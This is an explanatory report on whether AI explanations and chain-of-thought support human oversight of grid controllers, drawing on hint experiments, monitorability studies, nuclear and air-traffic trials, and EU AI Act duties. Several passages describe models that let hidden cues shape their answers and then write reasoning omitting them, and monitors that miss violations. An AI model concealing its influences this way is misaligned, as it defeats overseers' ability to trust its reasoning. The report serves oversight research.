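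In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a justification that didn't mention the cue. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer when the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In those cases, the written steps can't have been essential to the answer.

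In April 2025, Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers gave the models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often produced false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

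How often a model acknowledges a hint varies greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that an acknowledgement rate from a published study applies to, say, operators' notes about a power line.

### Evidence that arrives through a tool

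In most hint experiments the cue is in the user's message, but a language model that advises a control room would get much of its information from databases and other tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the cue's location matters. They gave 15 models, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also included either a plain summary of the user's own views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

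The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's views without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the cue with no record of the decision in the reasoning (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20).

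It was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models, by 0.03 to 0.21. All the models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the views from raw material. This difference remained when the researchers compared summaries and raw texts that the models had rated about equally clear, so the difficulty of understanding raw material does not fully explain it.

A comparable case on the grid might be a shift log containing a supervisor's complaint about cutting wind power. An adviser could read the complaint through a tool, recommend shifting output between generators instead, and write reasoning that mentions only line loadings. Gema and colleagues' tests differed considerably from this case, since they asked about opinions and inserted the tool calls themselves. But utilities should probably not assume that an adviser will mention everything it has read.

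One possible remedy is to instruct the model to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded less about cues in user messages, which is no improvement. The instruction is therefore worth testing on the particular model before anyone relies on it.

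### Whether newer models reveal more

More capable models have not reliably produced more informative written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on tasks and answered questions about what had happened, such as whether a change to the input had influenced GPT-6 Astra's answer. Averaged over ordinary tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths.

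OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. On several tasks the difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared texts of equal length. It remained in a test that included a patient's opinion in the prompts for health questions. The opinion shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning contained what looked like independent grounds for them. But on the same questions, the final answers cited the opinion more often than the older model's had. An auditor should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answer, since an influence missing from the reasoning may appear in the answer.

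A broader OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the decline could continue. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and some training methods make models better at adjusting their reasoning text on request. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Anthropic is more favourable about its model Opus 4.8, describing the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of its later behaviour. That is encouraging for predicting what a model will do, but a good prediction doesn't establish which evidence led to the action.

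### What a reader can learn from the steps

Even when the reasoning contains the step that mattered, a reader may not be able to pick it out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in solutions to mathematics problems:

importance = chance of the same final answer with the step − chance without committing to it

To estimate these chances, they stopped the reasoning at each point and let the model continue from there 50 times. This is close to the marginal effect in Mahale's replays, because the model regenerates everything after the step. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. The first had no effect on the answer. With the second, the model found a sign error in the position of one point, and the chance of its final answer,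 which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%.

Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but not on correct ones. Du and colleagues also found that the result is often nearly settled before the reasoning begins. With its long reasoning mode on, one small model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of its solutions, compared with 24% with the mode off.

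Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that two claims need separate evidence: that a model's stated reasoning reflects its computation, and that a monitor can use that reasoning to detect a particular problem. In their first case study, models looked for security flaws in program code. The researchers found a pattern in one model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, and neutralised it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random patterns, which suggests that the stated step had some connection to the computation.

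A jury of three other language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution. The jury chose the right grade out of three in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right in 53%. Across all the models tested, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one incorrect analysis, the jury accepted a claim about a memory error that two human experts rejected because the code could not behave that way.

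The second case study had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from a supposed authority, but seven kinds of internal analysis found no compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success also did not show that the reasoning was useful, because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. Anyone who claims that a grid adviser's written reasoning helps reviewers find errors should therefore compare reviews that include the reasoning with reviews of the diagnosis alone.

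A monitor can even miss more violations when it reads the reasoning of the model it is checking. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute points out that models from the same family may share blind spots, which gives a utility a reason to use a monitor from a different supplier.

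### The case for reading it anyway

Guan and colleagues reply that reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful. A model that multiplies two long numbers may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but any reader who knows the multiplication table can still follow the reasoning and spot a mistake. In their view, a lack of faithfulness matters only to the extent that it prevents a monitor from detecting what it is looking for.

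Hint experiments may also be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Suppose an incident text mentions a storm near L7, and the model therefore checks L7's readings first and finds the overload. Reasoning that cites only the readings omits the storm, but the readings may still have determined the diagnosis. For some of the small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness metrics. Reasoning that omits the storm would still not tell an investigator why the model checked L7 first.

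There is also direct evidence that explanations carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer generally helps other models predict its answers to altered questions. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two very small models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The benefit was much smaller in the tests by Gema and colleagues. Their monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at telling tailored answers from others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the reasoning raised the score by at most 0.02, with no clear benefit when the cue came from a tool.

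The benefit seems to depend on whether the task requires the model to reason with the information. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did better when a planted condition shaped the intermediate steps than when a cue mainly affected the final answer. The model's reasoning may therefore be more useful to a monitor when the task is a congestion estimate that takes several calculations than when it is an event label that the model can copy from a report.

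An engineer reviewing a diagnosis can check the reasoning for errors without assuming that it is faithful. If the limit of L7 is 550 MW in the reasoning but 500 MW in the log, the diagnosis needs to be rechecked, whether or not the wrong limit affected it. But even if the reasoning contains no errors and cites the measurements throughout, the engineer has to remove the measurements and run the model again to find out whether the model used them.

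## Experiments with nuclear crews and air traffic controllers

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still be no use to the operator, who has to notice when the AI controller is wrong and step in. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps. The most realistic ones come from nuclear power and air traffic control, where researchers have put professionals in simulators and varied how much information they received about the automation. Researchers usually call this transparency, a broader term than "explanation", since a display that shows a valve opening makes the automation more transparent even if it gives no reason.

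### Nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear plant. The first two dealt with automation of single components, such as controllers, protection functions and interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold). In the third, the automation carried out entire procedures.

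*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and gives further details of the component-level ones. In these, the more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and separate displays let operators follow individual controllers and programs. Operators also received spoken messages about what the automation was doing. With this information, they responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex.

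These results make sense because component automation can easily mislead people who can't see it. If an interlock keeps a pump from starting because a valve is shut, an operator who doesn't know about the interlock may waste time looking for a fault in the pump.

Telling operators why equipment failed may also improve their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In the first experiment, operators learned what equipment had failed but not why, and their awareness did not improve. In the second, operators who heard both reported better awareness than those who heard only what had failed or nothing at all. However, both results rely on a questionnaire, and van de Merwe and colleagues point out that it may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself. The faster responses are better evidence because they do not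 depend on the operators' opinions.

In the third experiment, the automation performed a cold start-up of the plant. Some operators had to infer what it was doing from the plant's readings. Others had two extra displays showing which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, the actions still to come and the actions already taken. The displays made no difference to workload, situation awareness, task completion or the operators' ratings of their own performance, but operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked the system's information less often.

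This experiment is the closest of the three to supervising an AI controller, and the extra displays resembled a live explanation trace. The operators may have watched the displays instead of the plant, or the displays may have made them more inclined to leave things to the automation. In the first two experiments, much of the information was next to the component it described, while in the third it was on separate screens. This placement might account for some of the difference, so the results don't show that procedure automation is harder to explain. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that developers should not assume the benefits extend to automation that acts as an independent agent.

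In their later study for Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning and colleagues warn that too much information about automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Their example of hidden automation that works well is a car's electronic stability control, which corrects a skid without telling the driver anything and saves thousands of lives a year. The same approach can go badly wrong when a sensor fails, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

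The wider evidence is mostly favourable, but only four of the 17 experiments in the review used experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues see a promising effect on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people respond to proposals or supervise automation. Eight of the experiments followed the same design model, which adds information in layers: what the system is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues consider that model unproven because the same layer contained different information in different experiments, and the results often did not match the predicted pattern.

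### Air traffic controllers and three levels of explanation

People might accept advice more readily if it is explained, or if it resembles what they would have done anyway. The EU project MAHALO tested these two qualities separately. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. It involved 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom the researchers excluded because of faulty data.

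Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. In every one, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to meet. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that detected conflicts and recommended a new heading for one of the aircraft. The advice came from one of three sources:

- a personal model, which imitated that controller's own solutions
- a group model, a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers
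- an "optimal" model, which ignored the controllers' habits and looked for a safe solution with a small detour.

There were also three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of possible speeds and headings, with red zones for those that would cause a conflict. The highest added text explaining the solution, including the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

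Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading, or choose a different manoeuvre. The Swedish group could also reject it outright. They rated their agreement and workload from 0 to 100 and their understanding of the advice from 1 to 6. Two scenarios in two countries give four cases, which the researchers analysed separately:

| Measure | Effect of more explanation | Effect of the source of the advice |
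|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No main effect; in one case it depended on the source | In three cases, but with different winners |
| Workload | None | In one case, barely significant |
| Response time | None | In one case: faster with personal than group advice |
| Acceptance | Not tested separately | Not tested separately; the nine combinations differed in three cases |
| Understanding | Not tested separately | Not tested separately; the nine combinations differed in two cases |

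The tests in the last two rows compared all nine combinations at once, so a significant result could come from the explanation, the source or both. For acceptance, the only significant follow-up comparisons were between sources at the same level of explanation. No follow-up comparison was significant for understanding.

Westin and colleagues had expected more explanation to produce more favourable responses. They found no significant main effect, and responses were slightly less favourable with more explanation. In the one case where explanation affected agreement, it raised agreement with the group model's advice and lowered agreement with the other two kinds of advice. This may be a coincidence, because the researchers ran 16 tests for such interactions (four measures in four cases), and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance. The single effect on workload may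 be a coincidence for the same reason.

The source of the advice mattered more, but its effect varied by scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimal advice than with the personal or group advice. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed least with the optimal advice, and in the other they agreed least with the group advice. One reason is that the "optimal" model behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy it acted early and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it acted late and aimed for more than 10.

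The personal models also matched the controllers' own choices poorly. Each relied on only six solutions per scenario, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time. In the first Italian scenario, with the lowest level of explanation, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own preference than the optimal advice was. The experiment therefore can't show much about the effect of advice that truly matches a controller's preference. An earlier study with 16 controllers, which Westin and colleagues summarise, avoided the problem by replaying the controllers' own past solutions in disguise. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster.

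### Why a clear explanation can lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers by how much separation they normally left between aircraft. Fuller explanations left responses unchanged or made them more favourable among controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimal model's target, but generally made the other controllers' responses less favourable. In the second Italian scenario, at the highest level of explanation, the first group typically kept the advised separation, while the second typically changed it by 2.6 nautical miles.

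The text told controllers what separation the advice aimed for, so those who preferred a different one could see at once that they disagreed. The evidence is tentative because each group had only seven or nine members. Of the 84 comparisons between groups (seven measures in four cases at three levels), 11 were significant, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

If this interpretation is right, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that an explanation is good. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the official summary of the MAHALO project, argues that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of bad advice. A utility that chose an explanation tool by how often operators accepted its advice could end up with the tool that best conceals bad advice. MAHALO could not test how well controllers catch errors, because none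 of its three models was designed to give wrong advice.

### Plain solutions, heat maps and storyboards

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) found more direct evidence against detailed explanations during live control. Roughly half of the 21 participants were experienced controllers or instructors, and the rest were students about to start work. An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts and presented them in one of three ways. The plain version showed only the new routes and the instructions for each aircraft. A heat map added the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the latest moment at which it would still work.

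Participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds, studied the proposal for up to a minute and then drew their own solution. They rated the plain version as more understandable than the storyboard and more acceptable than either of the others. Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions. All 11 experts preferred the plain version, mainly because it let them decide faster. Some controllers worried that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen.

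The explanations did not even seem to convey reasons better. For difficult conflicts, agreement with "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" averaged 3.44 out of 5 for each of the three versions. All the averages for understanding are multiples of one ninth, which 21 individual ratings could not produce, so they probably cover only some of the participants. The ratings are also self-reported, and someone can feel well informed after seeing a simple picture without being able to predict what the algorithm would do next.

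The EU project TAPAS reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes trials with Spanish operational staff on two tasks. The first was planning traffic flows a day ahead. A neural network proposed delays for individual flights, and a decision tree fitted to the network supplied the explanations. The planners found the explanations appropriate but said they would consult far less detail at work. They thought the detail would be useful for training and certification.

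The planners did want traceability. They preferred a summary for each sector of airspace, with the option of following a solution down to the flights it affected. They also pointed out that they already trusted an opaque algorithm for allocating delays because it had worked well for years.

The second task was resolving conflicts between aircraft in flight. The system showed only the facts of the conflict and a ranked list of solutions, without explaining how it had reached its advice. The controllers said this was enough and that they would rather see one solution by default. They wanted reliable advice more than explanations, and they valued seeing what a solution would do before choosing it.

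Hurter's experts were reluctant to accept solutions that weren't their own and worried about losing track of the situation, whereas the TAPAS controllers tended to accept them as long as they solved the conflict. The systems, traffic and amount of practice all differed, so it's hard to tell why the two groups responded as they did. Some of Hurter's students, unlike the experts, began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed something else.

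TAPAS also tested how well controllers supervised the automation. In some runs, the automation was in charge of resolving conflicts and then malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and took over. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues say they expected it from well-trained controllers, and no comparison group received more or less explanation. Perfect detection in a small test is also weak evidence. If controllers caught ten out of ten staged failures, for example, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Several controllers feared that years of only watching would erode the skills they need to take over.

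### Grid control rooms

Much less is known about grid operators. GridOptions, the advisory tool at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching connections. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues write in *GridOptions Tool* that its recommendations are for the next day or later the same day. It offers alternative plans that balance grid security and simplicity differently.

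GridOptions offers several plans to prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that an operator who can only accept or reject a single recommendation may fall into the habit of doing one or the other, but they report no experiment that tests this. They also note that the tool doesn't quantify its uncertainty, let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, or alert them when it recommends something for the first time.

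Their work is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, another paper from the project, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, reports that grid engineers today look for solutions by hand, test them in simulations and have few tools that suggest what to do. NESO, the electricity system operator in Great Britain, compared switching-optimisation tools and found that their user interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms and that they were not connected to operators' main control systems.

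The air traffic results offer some guidance until there are experiments with grid operators. GridOptions works hours ahead, like the TAPAS flow planners, so its users have time to follow a recommendation back to its causes. The operator watching L7 at 17:40 is more like a controller with two converging aircraft, which supports keeping the explanation to a sentence or two.

### Lowering the accuracy of an explanation step by step

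These studies compared more information with less, or one format with another. None varied fidelity, so they can't show whether raising a fidelity score from, say, 0.7 to 0.9 would help anyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, though with laypeople and an artificial task.

The researchers showed 200 online participants wiggly curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak or dip, 30 points wide, hidden among random bumps of similar size. The AI classified each curve only by whether it contained the added peak or the added dip. A coloured band, also 30 points wide, marked the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. For some participants, the band covered the added peak or dip completely. For others, the researchers shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

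Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Band in the right place | Correct predictions | Could describe the pattern | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Readers given explanations that were 70% correct did barely better than guessing, and lowering correctness to 55% made little difference. The effect of lowering it from 100% to 85% is unclear. The estimate is a loss of 6.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A method that raises correctness from 55% to 70% could therefore look like clear progress in a technical comparison but help readers little.

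Even perfect explanations worked for only some people. With the band fully in place, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others stayed close to guessing. When asked what pattern the AI used, nine of those 23 described the wrong one and two described none. In the 70% and 55% conditions, nobody scored above 75%.

The last column shows that surveys can be a misleading way to evaluate explanations. At 55% correctness, more than a third of participants believed they understood an AI whose decisions they could hardly predict. Participants' ratings were related to their actual accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

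The percentages don't translate directly into other fidelity scores. An overlap of 85% is not equivalent to a surrogate agreeing with its controller 85% of the time, or to an infidelity of 0.15. The participants also had no knowledge of the subject. A grid operator might notice if an explanation highlighted the wrong line, or might be misled because that line also looked plausible. Since every group received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

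### Wrong explanations and over-reliance

Baer and colleagues summarise three experiments in which other researchers gave people plainly wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made participants, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, wrong explanations made participants less accurate at classifying architectural styles, both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

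The lasting effect in the architecture experiment suggests that if operators learn how a grid behaves partly from an adviser's explanations, false explanations could impair their judgment even when the adviser is switched off. This is an inference from a very different task, but it supports checking explanations carefully before using them in training, where the air traffic staff found them most useful.

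An accurate explanation can also do harm if its mere presence makes people less critical. *WebXAII* (2025) defines over-reliance as the tendency to agree with an AI even when it is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent text from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

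Baer and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance. Research on automation in general suggests that both effects can occur together. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that people usually accept and reject advice more accurately when they can see the reasons for it, but that some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing.

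Letting people choose how much information an automated system shows them doesn't seem to improve their use of its advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who managed uncrewed vehicles on a computer and found no evidence of improvement.

Another option is to make users check the AI's advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. For the L7 decision, an operator might have to check the L7 reading against a neighbouring line. This takes time, so a utility would have to limit it to decisions that can wait.

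### Measuring supervision

Overall accuracy can improve while operators miss more of the controller's errors. Suppose a utility runs 200 recommendations past its operators in a simulator and makes 20 of them wrong on purpose. It then repeats the exercise with explanations. The figures are invented:

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice replaced with a safe action | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
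| Wrong advice replaced with another unsafe action | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sound advice rejected | 36 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Advice rightly accepted or rejected | 78% | 89.5% |

With explanations, the total in the last row improves, but the operators accept 60% of the wrong recommendations, up from 40%. The total improves only because correct recommendations are far more common than wrong ones, and the operators now reject far fewer of the correct ones. Errors are probably rarer still in a real control room, so the problem would be even harder to see in the overall figure.

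Three separate shares make it visible:

correct overrides = wrong recommendations replaced with a safe action ÷ all wrong recommendations

missed errors = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

needless overrides = sound recommendations rejected ÷ all sound recommendations

The first two don't add up to 100%, because an operator can recognise bad advice and still choose a bad alternative. In the example, correct overrides fall from 50% to 35%.

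The figures can also show whether the operators became better judges or merely more agreeable. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the ability to tell wrong advice from sound advice as

d′ = z( share of wrong advice rejected ) − z( share of sound advice rejected )

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Without explanations, the operators reject 60% of the wrong advice and 20% of the sound advice, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. With explanations, the shares are 40% and 5%, and d′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.4. The operators in the example have become slightly better at telling the two apart, but so much more willing to accept advice that they miss more errors. The explanations may be worth keeping, together with a safeguard that makes operators check more before accepting.

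When the automation acts by itself, operators have no recommendation to reject, so the comparable measures are the share of staged malfunctions they notice and how quickly they intervene. The nuclear experiments used measures of this kind and also counted how often operators verified the system's information. A drop in that count can reveal declining vigilance before anyone misses a fault.

Time to decide is only meaningful relative to a deadline. Mussi and colleagues use the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. L7 has to be back under its limit by 17:55 and the shift from A to B takes five minutes, so the last time to decide is 17:50. The operator has ten minutes, which is enough to read a one-minute explanation. If the flow were above the load dump rating, the deadline would be 17:45, and the operator would have to order the shift at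 once or cut off customers. A utility can therefore report the share of decisions that operators make in time. It should report this separately for wrong advice, because operators who accept all advice immediately would also decide in time.

Researchers would have to vary the explanation and the advice independently, as Baer and colleagues propose, to find out what fidelity contributes. With the stuck meter on L7, for example, a faithful explanation would cite the false reading, and the operator could compare it with neighbouring lines and find the fault. An unfaithful one might cite the evening peak, which gives the operator nothing to check. If fidelity helps supervision, operators given faithful explanations should miss fewer of the staged errors.

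Such an experiment would need many staged errors. If crews missed 8 of 20 errors with one kind of explanation and 12 of 20 with another, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 100 staged errors with each kind of explanation to reliably detect a true difference between miss rates of 40% and 60%. That would probably require many crews, because operators who meet one error after another soon start to expect them.

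## What EU law requires, and how an auditor can test it

The EU's AI Act requires that the people who supervise certain infrastructure systems can detect malfunctions, stay alert to over-reliance and override the output. It gives no figure for how often they must succeed or how faithful an explanation must be. Anyone who tests explanations against a number therefore has to choose and defend the metric.

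### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a grid controller counts as high-risk therefore depends mostly on what "safety component" means.

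Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended that definition in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

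The controller that relieves line L7 would probably qualify by either route, since an overloaded line can start a fire and a cascade of failures can cut power to hospitals. A program that only decides when a battery should buy cheap electricity probably would not. Recital 55 of the original Act describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A supplier could therefore argue that the L7 controller does not qualify, because it is in constant use and so is part of how the grid functions. However, recitals are not binding, and the failure test in the new definition supports including the controller.

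In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes one of their examples, a program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The program counts as a safety component whatever the supplier calls it, because its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. That example concerns consumer products, but for the uses in Annex III the supplier's stated purpose carries more weight.

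Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification, so an advisory tool like GridOptions would not be exempt merely because an operator makes the final choice. The Commission would also assess linked systems as a whole, so a language model and the grid software it calls would count as one system if their joint output shapes a high-risk decision.

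A supplier can still claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as converting fault reports to a standard format. The supplier must document that assessment and, as Cooley notes, register the system.

### When the duties start

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards were late and that the national bodies that are supposed to assess compliance were late too.

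The Act covers a controller already in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley adds that a supplier can keep selling units of the same type as long as the design stays materially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For learned controllers, people will probably argue about whether retraining the network on a new season's data is a significant design change.

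### What the Act requires

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A utility that builds a controller for its own grid is both.

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Which fields each record contains |
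| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Whether each decision needs an explanation, and how faithful it must be |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override it and stop it | How reliably they must do so |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, at least six months | How much longer is appropriate |
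| 73 | The provider reports and investigates serious incidents | What records the investigators will have |

The logs required by Article 12 have three purposes: identifying risks and major modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. A log can serve all three without showing why the controller chose one action over another.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring explanations. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The instructions must also be correct and complete, but this standard doesn't cover the explanations of individual decisions. A supplier could accurately describe its explanation software even if the software produced unfaithful explanations.

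The Act does require numbers in one place, Article 9, under which providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider could include a fidelity metric but does not have to, and it could choose one that is impossible to fail, such as the additive score of 1.00 for the fault detector. Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics, but the accuracy of a decision is different from the accuracy of its explanation.

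There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold out, because fidelity metrics differ so much that a single legal minimum would make little sense before people agree on what to measure. But without one, the supplier's choice of metric matters a great deal, so an auditor should ask who chose it and whether they had already seen the results when they chose it.

### Six months of logs and two days to report

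Mahale points out that providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for as little as six months. If a controller mishandled overloads in January and someone noticed the pattern in September, the general description of the software would still exist, but the records of the January decisions might not. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under a company's own control. When a utility's adviser calls a model on another company's servers, nobody may hold the complete trace.

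A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has to report such a disruption within two days of learning of it. A blackout that engineers repair overnight might not count as irreversible, but it would still be a serious incident if somebody died as a result.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Testing an archived copy is a safe way to comply, because it leaves the original unchanged.

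Mahale says the duty to investigate has been in force since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone Article 73. But the amendment postponed the rule in Article 6 that makes the Annex III systems high-risk. Until December 2027, a provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system that the duty covers.

### No right to an explanation for infrastructure decisions

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. It excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. A family that loses electricity because a controller disconnected its street therefore cannot use Article 86 to get an explanation from the utility.

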